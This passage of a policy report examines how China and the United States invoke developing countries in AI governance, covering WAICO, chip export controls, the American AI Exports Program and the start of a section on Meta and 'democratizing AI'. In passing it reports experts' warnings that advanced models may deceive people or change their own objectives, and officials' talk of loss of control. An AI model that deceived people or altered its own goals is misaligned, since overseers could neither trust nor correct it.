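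MK's column contains the most specific proposal. India would open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary pacing agreement, with independent evaluators inside the companies and a fixed review date. To keep the agreement from freezing the existing hierarchy, India would also demand wider access, computing power for public-interest uses and systems in local languages. Agreed capability thresholds would trigger extra tests or a temporary halt. India's ministers agreed in Seoul in 2024 to work on such thresholds, so their successors could take up the idea without contradicting anything India has signed.

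## China's claim of an equal right to develop AI

India used its summit to put development ahead of safety. China makes a broader claim, that every country has an equal right to develop AI without obstruction by others. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), a speech at the UN, Ma said that every country, large or small, rich or poor, has "the right to AI development" and that AI governance could not be "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations".

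China has made it state policy to object that AI rules serve a rich-country agenda. It is an unusual country to make this objection, because it calls itself a developing country while its companies compete with American ones near the frontier. American limits on chip sales hold Chinese companies back more than those of any other country, so a right to develop AI without obstruction would benefit Chinese companies such as DeepSeek far more than Kenyan ones.

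### The claim in Chinese documents

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip export controls and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China asserted in the initiative that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and barriers that disrupt the supply chain.

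The Initiative also addressed safety. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes its support for UN discussions on "an international institution to govern AI". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Its memo collects encouraging statements by Chinese officials and scholars and leaves out the discouraging ones, but the quotation comes from the foreign ministry's own text.

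In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. The resolution covers only civilian AI and is not binding, so countries gave up little by supporting it. That September China promised developing countries ten training courses and seminars by the end of 2025.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai. The plan's 13 points range from computing infrastructure to energy use, and MIRI quotes its call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Li also proposed a new international organization.

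China has consistently asked for something specific on access to AI, but it has been much vaguer on safety. Ma urged governments to resist "overstretching" the idea of national security, which is Beijing's usual way of objecting to the chip controls. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi repeated the complaint in July 2026. On safety, none of these documents names a capability at which a developer should stop. When ministers in Seoul agreed in 2024 to work on such thresholds, China attended the summit but did not sign their statement.

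### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On July 16, 2026, in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Pakistan's Ishaq Dar among the signatories, two months before his warning about gatekeeping. Eight more governments signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November China counted 38 founding members.

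SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 participating countries: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. It repeats a Chinese estimate that these countries hold nearly half the world's population. The share is closer to 40%, and more than two in five of those people are Chinese. India, Bangladesh, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico are not on the list. China therefore has the consent of many developing countries, but not most.

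Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO, China's organization, in July and signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing of frontier models in September. They were three of the five developing countries that signed the call. Although the two initiatives come from rival camps, these governments evidently saw no contradiction between wanting Chinese help and wanting rules for the largest developers, so China can't fairly cite their membership as support for its own view of pacing.

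WAICO's powers are modest. It deals only with civilian AI, according to an article-by-article reading of the agreement by Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law. It is supposed to match members that need AI with members that supply it, promote capacity building and open-source work, support the UN's efforts, and align members' development strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these functions would let it inspect a company, require a test or delay a release. Magliveras thinks WAICO could later adopt legally binding principles without another treaty.

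A council of all the members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26 and 18 votes could then carry a decision, so China has no formal veto. But it will host the headquarters and will probably pay more than anyone else, though the agreement also allows money from other governments, companies and individuals.

WAICO has not yet had time to help anyone. The agreement establishing it takes effect after three countries ratify it. China's legislature did so on November 6, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that the organization was still being set up, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

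### What China has given so far

Chinese officials say the help began well before WAICO. In 2025 Ma said China's capacity-building plan had "extensively empowered" fields including health care, farming and disaster warning, but he gave no sums and named no countries. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, listed the UN resolution, two cooperation plans and WAICO itself as "international public goods" that China had supplied. He also said China helps other countries build models in their own languages, which would be valuable, but he gave no examples.

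China's most specific promise is 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries. Xiao Qian, a vice-dean at Tsinghua University, cites it in Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) as evidence that China treats AI as a global public good. Spread over the G77's 130 or so members, there would be fewer than 40 places for each. That many would still matter to a ministry with two people who understand machine learning, and they would cost China very little.

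China's largest contribution is the open-weight models that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI train at their own expense. Xi reaffirmed the commitment to open source in July, but it may become hard to keep. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that frontier models cost so much to train that companies will want to charge for them, and that stronger models are more dangerous to release. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies adds that, according to media reports, access to Chinese open models could be restricted in some ways.

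Whether China keeps its strong AI models open would test its claim to an equal right to develop AI. If Beijing kept them open when its companies would earn more by closing them, it would be giving up income for the countries it says it speaks for. If it closed them on national security grounds, it would be doing what it accuses Washington of doing. It already restricts exports of some minerals that chipmakers and the energy industry need.

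### Di Dongsheng on winning third countries

In *China's AI Strategy*, a translation of a September 2025 essay, the Chinese scholar Di explains why China might benefit from giving AI away. Di argues that data and cash flow may decide the contest with the United States, which computing power and algorithms won't settle. More than six billion people live outside the two countries, and Di expects whichever side's AI takes in their data and earns money from them to improve faster.

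Di therefore wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, from self-driving cars and diagnostic systems to military software. He recommends a "land-grabbing" mentality, in which China takes these markets as cheaply as it can, "even at a loss if necessary". He compares the open-source approach to Mao Zedong's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside.

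Di is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, not a government spokesman, and his essay appeared in a university publication. His translators say he often talks with officials, including some at the foreign ministry and the state planning commission, but nobody has shown that the government adopted his advice. The tobacco companies' letters were much stronger evidence, because the people who wrote them were spending the money. Di's essay shows that a well-connected scholar thought the strategic case was worth making in public, and that this case fits what Chinese companies were already doing.

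Di's argument also has a gap, because a company that publishes a model's weights gets neither data nor money from someone who runs the model on their own computer. His plan works only if free models lead customers to things that China sells or operates, such as cloud services, cars and hospital systems. So the purely open part of China's offer serves his strategy least directly and helps poor countries most.

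Others outside China describe the policy in much the way Di hopes it will work. Schaefer calls WAICO "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its chips, models and services. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether it will lead to real pluralism or to Chinese standards. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

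Some people make the same complaint about China, saying that it is pulling up the ladder behind it. The spokeswoman Mao Ning denied this and pointed to cheap equipment and zero tariffs as ladders that China had built (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). A country that buys AI sold at a loss gains, at least until the price rises. A buyer in Dakar has much more reason to care how hard it would be to switch suppliers than whether the seller's motive was strategic.

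### Beijing's answer to the call for pacing

The Chinese government answered Amodei's September essay within two days. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive AI development. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* adds that Beijing said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook".

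Guo's reported words contain no argument about whether frontier AI should slow down. He may have been replying mainly to another part of the essay, where Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to stop Chinese companies from renting computers abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) presents the Chinese reaction as an answer to his request for these restrictions.

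This exchange is weak evidence of Beijing's motives. A Chinese government deeply worried about losing control of AI would have rejected a plan designed to keep it behind, and so would one that cared only about winning. If American companies had simply offered to slow down on their own, Chinese companies would have gained, and Beijing would have had little reason to complain. The timing was also bad, because days earlier the US cyber defense agency had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of stealing the capabilities of American models, and Xi and Donald Trump were about to meet. Trump refused to slow down because China might catch up.

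China's advisers gave a fuller answer on December 2 at a university-hosted forum in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays their remarks from a South China Morning Post report published the next day. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gao said the authorities should not hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another".

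Gao made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives, which he would restrict. These are close to the self-improving systems that alarm Amodei, but Amodei wants limits before such systems appear, while Gao wants them only for the systems themselves. Gao's rule would work if developers could identify those systems in advance. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the panel, warned that leading companies might not know beforehand when a model would cross the boundaries they had set.

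Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to company heads setting the pace and said that evidence and markets should decide it. He wanted to treat AI safety like civil aviation, with strict requirements and freedom to innovate. That comparison may imply more oversight than he intended, because regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and countries coordinate their safety standards through a UN agency under a treaty. Frontier AI has no comparable certification or treaty.

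In the remarks Faisal quotes, neither Gao nor Gong mentioned developing countries. They argued for Chinese development on its own merits, which is more candid than arguing for it on behalf of Africa. It is unclear how far they spoke for the government. Xinhua's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), leaves out Gao's slogan and quotes Harry Shum, who chairs the host university's council, as saying that the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do.

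### Binding rules at home

China has had binding AI rules for longer than the European Union or California. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require any company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By March 2025 regulators had registered 346 such services. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to get official approval before release. Since September 2025 Chinese platforms have also had to label AI-generated content.

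DeepSeek and Moonshot developed under binding rules, so Chinese officials plainly do not believe that such rules must stop a developing country from building AI. This is good evidence against the idea that China simply dislikes regulation.

However, the rules are narrower than they look, because they govern what an AI service tells people in China. The supporting standard lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. A laboratory could train a model able to design a pathogen, and the measures wouldn't apply if it used the model internally or sold access only abroad. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, says that China regulates applications closely but places only modest requirements on the underlying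 models. China hasn't finished a general AI law. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes an unofficial expert draft from 2024 that would have exempted some open-source models from many requirements.

Concern in China about an AI catastrophe is older than the dispute over pacing. In 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. An iFlytek executive told China Daily (2023) that Chinese companies did not want one, but South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* found experts in mainland China and Hong Kong who did. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the call, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng, Yao and Xue now help lead China's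 counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes.

In July 2026 Xi said that countries must refine measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but she doubts that China's leaders use the term as Western safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, control can also refer to political control or to reliance on domestic technology. According to Lu, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but now that those models are approaching the frontier, China must take it seriously to be credible abroad. She leaves open whether officials will act on what they say.

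All this makes it hard to dismiss Chinese talk of safety as insincere. But China's domestic rules show only that the government accepts rules it writes and enforces itself. Its objection to rich countries' AI rules could still be a way to keep out inspectors and limits it doesn't control.

### Whether China has accepted any duty abroad

China has accepted no international obligation that would bind its own frontier developers. The declarations it joined at the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi summits are not binding. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement about the armed forces. The WAICO agreement is a binding treaty, but the only duty of members that Magliveras mentions is paying their contributions. China did not join the Finnish and Norwegian call at its launch, and the three Chinese companies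 that signed in Seoul missed their deadline.

Few governments have accepted such a duty. The United States has not, and the EU binds developers through its own law. China's position matters more than most countries' because a global limit would have to apply to its companies.

In 2018 China told a UN meeting that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and in 2023 it abstained on the first General Assembly resolution on the subject. It has taken a similar position in its AI diplomacy, accepting language about how people should use AI but avoiding anything that would limit what its companies may build.

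China does fairly well on the consistency test over time, because its officials have made the same case since 2023, but less well across subjects. It calls the UN the main channel for AI governance but founded its own organization outside the UN. That organization is open to every state, and António Guterres attended the signing. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted humanity to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". Three years later Guo responded to a proposal to slow down with a charge of fear-mongering. This is more a change of emphasis than a contradiction, because stopping a dangerous system is different from slowing all of them.

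China has given up little to support this claim. Training places are cheap, open models also win customers, and China would benefit most from an end to chip controls. It did make one real sacrifice outside AI in September 2025, when Li Qiang said that China would not seek new special treatment as a developing country in World Trade Organization negotiations. China still calls itself a developing country and keeps the privileges it already had, but it gave up a claim that poorer countries still make.

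The concession test has produced no clear result because nobody has granted what China asks. The UN's Global Dialogue gave developing countries a forum, which China welcomed while continuing to ask for more, but the forum can't make rules. Washington offered weaker versions of its best chips, and Di notes that Beijing officially rejected them. The rejection could mean that Beijing wanted independence from American chips more than the chips themselves, or only that the offer was poor.

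A fair test of China's claim would need an offer that limits American and Chinese developers equally, with inspectors in both countries and no clause preserving anyone's lead. Neither Trump nor Amodei has proposed one. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in 2025 that China was ready to discuss "robust rules" under the UN. A rule covering only systems that can rewrite their own objectives would take Gao at his word. Beijing could also act without waiting for Washington, by asking WAICO's council to adopt binding safety tests and accepting them for Moonshot and Alibaba.

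## The United States' rejection of global AI governance in the name of developing countries

The United States invokes developing countries to argue against UN rules for AI, while China invokes them when it asks for such rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, gave the fullest American version of the argument at India's summit in February 2026, where he told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Washington's opposition is therefore public, but it is less clear what the appeal to poorer countries adds to a position the United States already held.

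### The case Kratsios made

Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he said fear had kept from delivering abundance for decades. He argued that building AI policy around safety and speculative risks holds back competition, protects dominant companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He also argued that it gives power to central authorities, which makes tyranny more likely. He wanted each country to govern its own use of AI, mostly through rules for particular sectors, and to adopt the best technology on sale while its own companies develop theirs. He called this "real AI sovereignty".

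Kratsios didn't explain how safety rules would do this damage, but one plausible mechanism is the fixed cost of compliance, which is hardest on small firms. Licensing also lets a few officials decide who may build AI. A global licensing body would concentrate that power further, and a company in a small country couldn't escape the body's decisions by moving abroad.

Some of his advice has support from people who don't sell American technology. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls it infeasible for most countries to build every layer of AI themselves. His priorities also match those of many governments. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), governments were the only group to rank capacity building first in the consultations before the UN's dialogue in Geneva, while most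 other groups put safety first.

The claim that safety rules isolate developing countries is weaker, and Kratsios himself gave the best reason to doubt it. He said developing countries face two barriers to adopting AI that rich ones don't, a lack of financing and a shortage of technical skills, and neither is a safety rule. The comparison with nuclear power doesn't help him much either. Much of the public's fear of nuclear power followed the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, so the history also supports setting strict rules before an accident.

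### The diffusion framework

Kratsios's best evidence that restrictions can shut countries out was an American rule, the diffusion framework that the Biden administration issued in its last days. It would have let 18 allies, all of them high-income economies, buy advanced AI chips almost freely. It would have capped most other countries at about 50,000 leading chips each through 2027. India's national AI program alone wanted twice as many chips, though not all of those are leading ones. Governments and companies that met American security conditions could have bought more than the cap allowed.

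*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the purpose as giving access to buyers "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". A poorer country's access to AI would therefore have depended on safety conditions written in a rich one, which is what Kratsios warned about in New Delhi.

The rule would hardly have affected the poorest countries, because a buyer could import up to about 1,700 leading chips a year without drawing on the national cap. It would have hurt countries with large data center plans, such as India, Brazil and Malaysia. One government made the rule, without the UN or a treaty. It shows that a single powerful state can shut others out, which many developing countries give as their reason for wanting global rules.

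The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, amid protests from industry and from American allies and partners, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same day, the Commerce Department warned that using certain chips made by the Chinese company Huawei could violate American export controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. Countries in the second tier gained easier access to American chips and a reason to avoid Huawei's, the main alternative.

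### Paris, New Delhi and the UN

The United States' refusal to sign the Paris summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI in February 2025 is hard to reconcile with the New Delhi speech. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists reducing digital divides first among its priorities and calls for helping developing countries build AI capacity. It also calls on governments to avoid market concentration, which fits Kratsios's stated worry about incumbents. Eighteen developing countries signed, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Rwanda and Djibouti, as did the African Union Commission. The administration may have disliked other passages, such as those on gender equality and the UN's planned dialogue on AI.

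A year later the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration. Brookings reads this as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. That explains why it signed in New Delhi but not why it refused in Paris, where the text was also voluntary. The New Delhi text left out the word "safety", which may have mattered. By then the administration also had a program for selling AI abroad and wanted India, the host, as a customer.

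At the UN, the United States opposed even bodies that make no rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, partly to bridge digital divides. In February 2026, the month of Kratsios's speech, the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members, and the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that she called the panel and the dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate and told the UN not to stifle technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

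The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members cast no vote. Uruguay's delegate, who spoke for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote and asked for international frameworks that guarantee "the fair inclusion of developing countries". The panel reviews evidence and has no power to regulate. Its members come from all five UN regions, which gives scientists from poorer countries some of the voice they have lacked in other AI forums.

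In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had just called there for regulation of AI and large technology companies. The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), which quotes him, also describes a narrow deal that week between the United States and China on AI incidents. The United States is evidently willing to make bilateral agreements on AI risk, which give other governments even less say than a UN process would.

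| Occasion | What the United States did | What its officials stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Refused to sign the statement | Opportunity over safety, and the cost of heavy regulation |
| General Assembly, February 2026 | Voted against the scientific panel's membership | Sovereignty, UN overreach and strategic competition |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Signed the declaration and rejected global governance | Harm to developing countries, protection of incumbents and central control |
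| Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | Sent a White House adviser | Adoption, economic growth and liberty |
| General Assembly, September 2026 | Rejected international control of AI | Growth and American leadership |

The American position barely changed between Paris and New York. The United States emphasized developing countries in New Delhi, where many listeners represented such countries and could buy American AI. Speakers often choose the reason that will matter most to their audience, and that isn't dishonest. But if harm to poor countries were a main reason for the policy, it should have been prominent at the UN too, where most members are poor or middle-income.

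### Aid cuts and the exports program

Kratsios offered several programs in place of global rules. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025, helps American companies sell complete AI packages abroad, from chips and data storage to models and applications. In New Delhi, Kratsios added a plan to include buyers' own AI companies in the packages, and the Tech Prosperity Corps, which would send Peace Corps volunteers to help countries use AI in public services. He also announced AI programs at several American finance agencies and a new fund at the World Bank.

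These offers fit the barriers he named. A health ministry with no engineers could use a volunteer who knows how to deploy a model, and a country that can't borrow cheaply could use a loan. But neither Kratsios nor the summary in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gave a funding amount for any of them.

The same administration had already cancelled most American foreign aid. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the end of 83% of the programs of the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), and the agency closed that July. The cuts ended most of Power Africa, which had worked to bring electricity to Africans, who cannot use AI without it. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, one of the agencies Kratsios named as a source of AI financing, also nearly closed in 2025.

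Rubio defended the cuts by arguing that trade and investment help poor countries more than charity. A person can sincerely believe that, and some African economists do. But trade and aid reach different people. The Export-Import Bank, also on Kratsios's list, finances sales of American goods, and buyers have to repay its loans. This suits a profitable telecom company in Lagos better than a district hospital in Malawi. The International Development Finance Corporation does have a mandate to serve poorer countries, and in late 2025 Congress raised the limit on its financing from $60 billion to $205 billion. American money for AI in poor countries could therefore still become substantial.

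So far the exports program has mostly selected sellers. The Commerce Department invited proposals in April 2026, and the chosen groups may get government advocacy, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Companies had submitted 78 applications by the summer. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department chose 33 groups in November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) Companies could not apply for help with a particular foreign sale until November 30, more than nine months after the speech, so the program can't have delivered much to any poor country by early December.

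The largest deals are going to buyers who need no help with financing. In November the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement that lets Qatar, one of the world's richest countries, import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil 2026) had warned in June against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Companies left to choose their own customers will usually choose buyers in Qatar over buyers in Malawi, so a program run that way would do least for the countries that Kratsios said were falling behind.

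The program's rules also limit a buyer's choice. Kratsios promised an AI ecosystem without "vendor-lock-in", or dependence on a supplier that is costly to leave. But the packages exclude Chinese companies and technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Washington has security reasons for this, and a buyer can still get Chinese models elsewhere. The Brookings researchers agree with Kratsios that few countries can build everything, but they recommend spreading purchases among several suppliers. That is harder when one supplier sells the whole system.

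### Licenses for Brazil and Southeast Asia

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally repealed most of the diffusion framework and now requires a license to export advanced American chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. All of these except Singapore are developing countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports the official reason, a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there will end up elsewhere.

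The second part of the rule applies worldwide and deals with remote access, in which a company rents computing power abroad instead of importing chips. A seller now needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centers count as one. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, fewer than half as many chips as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

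The rule addresses a real problem. Days earlier, the press had reported allegations that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials who inspected Megaspeed's subsidiary found server racks with no chips in them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The rule is also narrower than the diffusion framework it replaced, because it singles out five countries, while the framework capped chip exports to most of the world. Buyers in India and in every African country not under embargo can get chips without the new licenses, unless they serve large Chinese customers.

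But the rule makes it hard to take the New Delhi speech at face value. Kratsios said of the data centers that American companies would build for other countries, "They build it; it's yours." Yet the November rule still restricts chips after they are sold. A data center owner in Jakarta who wants to rent a large share of their American chips to a Chinese company may need permission from Washington. A government does not fully control its AI infrastructure if another government can block customers from renting it.

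American-owned buyers in the five countries are exempt from the new license requirement, though the exporter must report the sale. So an American cloud company's data center in the Malaysian state of Johor can get chips without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one. This protects incumbents much more directly than California's SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on the largest developers. The groups chosen for the exports program may also get their licenses reviewed first, which gives a Brazilian buyer one more reason to choose an approved American package.

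The five governments had no say before the rule took effect, because the Commerce Department issued it without the usual advance notice and comment. It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. None of the reported reactions was hostile. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared and didn't want to become a transit point for chips bound for China, and Indonesia and Singapore were reviewing the rule. In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call to give companies clearer guidance. Governments that depend on American chips have good reason to be polite, so their restraint is weak evidence that they approve.

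Washington has also changed its terms often. It proposed the tiers in January 2025, dropped them in May, and required new licenses in November 2026. In between, it eased its policy on selling some chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Washington can cut off models as well as chips. Tanner and colleagues cite a July article by their co-author Cameron Kerry arguing that the administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models "scorches its hopes to export American AI". A finance minister deciding whether to build a health service on American AI would reasonably worry more about changing terms and lost access than about a UN panel.

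### What the appeal to developing countries adds

The remedy test gives a clear result on international rules, because no treaty could satisfy Kratsios, however many poor countries had helped to write it. He told governments not to join efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". By that standard, a weak agreement is pointless and a strong one is an intrusion. He does support some regulation, including American laws to protect children, intellectual property and workers. But the obvious remedy for the complaint that developing countries are shut out is to include them, and his government voted against the panel that did so.

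His use of "equity" suggests the same thing. In New Delhi he listed climate and equity among the "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that he said serve as excuses for bureaucracy. In American politics the word often refers to diversity programs, and he may have meant only those. At the UN, though, equity usually means a fair share for poorer countries, and many of his listeners would have understood it that way. The complaint that AI rules exclude the poor is about fairness, yet he used it against safety rules a few sentences after dismissing equity.

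The administration has given up little for developing countries. It cut the programs that cost it money and kept or expanded those that help American companies sell. Washington did lose some control over where chips went when it abandoned the diffusion framework, but American chipmakers had lobbied hard for that too. Officials are frank about the commercial purpose when they speak to American companies. The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes an under secretary saying that America's leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies".

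The appeal to developing countries let Kratsios ask foreign governments to refuse international rules for their own benefit, rather than so that American companies could grow. It also let him portray people who want safety rules as keeping the poor out, and gave Washington an answer to China, which was offering the same countries AI along with talk of equal rights. Kratsios may well believe that American AI will help these countries, and in many cases it will. But the appeal looks strategic on global governance, because the United States held its position before it made this argument and kept to it in forums where its officials gave other reasons.

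Some developing countries accept part of the American case. Argentina, El Salvador and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, in June 2026, and 34 countries signed a joint statement with the United States in favor of a pro-growth approach to AI. But Kazakhstan also belongs to China's AI organization and signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for testing frontier models. A country can buy American AI without refusing global governance, though Kratsios presented the two as a single choice.

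## Meta, OpenAI and the promise to democratize AI

American officials offered developing countries access to AI in place of a say in global rules. AI companies often make a similar offer and call it democratizing AI. Meta has used the idea to argue against rules in California and Europe. OpenAI uses it mostly to win governments as customers.

### Four meanings of democratizing AI

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things that AI companies mean by the phrase.

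| What a company democratizes | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI tools | A free chatbot |
| Development | More people can build or modify AI | Publishing a model's weights |
| Profits | More people share in the money | A binding promise to donate part of any enormous profits |
| Governance | The people affected influence decisions about AI | A law, a public hearing or a citizens' assembly |

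Democratizing the use, development or profits of AI means widening access to them, which can do good or harm. Seger and colleagues give the example of drug-discovery software. Few people outside the pharmaceutical industry would gain from using it, and someone could use it to find new poisons. A country might therefore choose to let only a few licensed researchers use it and share the medicines widely. Because a democratic decision can favor restriction, Seger and colleagues put democratic governance ahead of the other three meanings. They advise companies that only mean "make available to everyone" to say so.

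Suppose a company plans to offer everyone in Ghana a free chatbot for medical advice, which would democratize its use. Ghana's parliament then proposes a bill requiring the company to test the chatbot in Twi, a widely spoken local language, before releasing it. The company lobbies against the bill, arguing that the delay would deprive poor patients of help. If the company wins, more Ghanaians get the chatbot sooner, but their elected representatives have less control over it. The company could be right that the test isn't worth the wait, but offering the chatbot for free doesn't make the decision to skip the test democratic.

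Researchers, like companies, are vague about what democratizing AI means. In *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a study of papers on language processing and machine learning, 75% of the papers that discussed democratization gave no goal for it, and 59% didn't explain how it would happen. The stated goals were mostly wider access and use.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that democratizing AI effectively requires democratic governance, and counts Meta's Community Forums as an early step. In these forums, Meta and Stanford University brief a roughly representative group of ordinary people on a question and ask what they think. The 2024 forum on AI drew about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye. This was a real attempt to hear from people in developing countries, whom AI companies seldom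 consult. But Meta commissions the forums and can ignore the answers, which it couldn't do with a law.

### Meta's letter and California's SB 1047

Meta has called its models open since 2023, but how open they are has changed several times.

| Date | What Meta did | Reason Meta gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers | Preventing misuse |
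| July 2023 | Released Llama 2 free for most commercial uses | Wider access, and safety through outside scrutiny |
| Summer 2024 | Opposed California's SB 1047 | Liability would deter open releases |
| July 2024 | Released Llama 3.1 with a letter in favor of open models | Access, safety, less concentrated power and its own independence |
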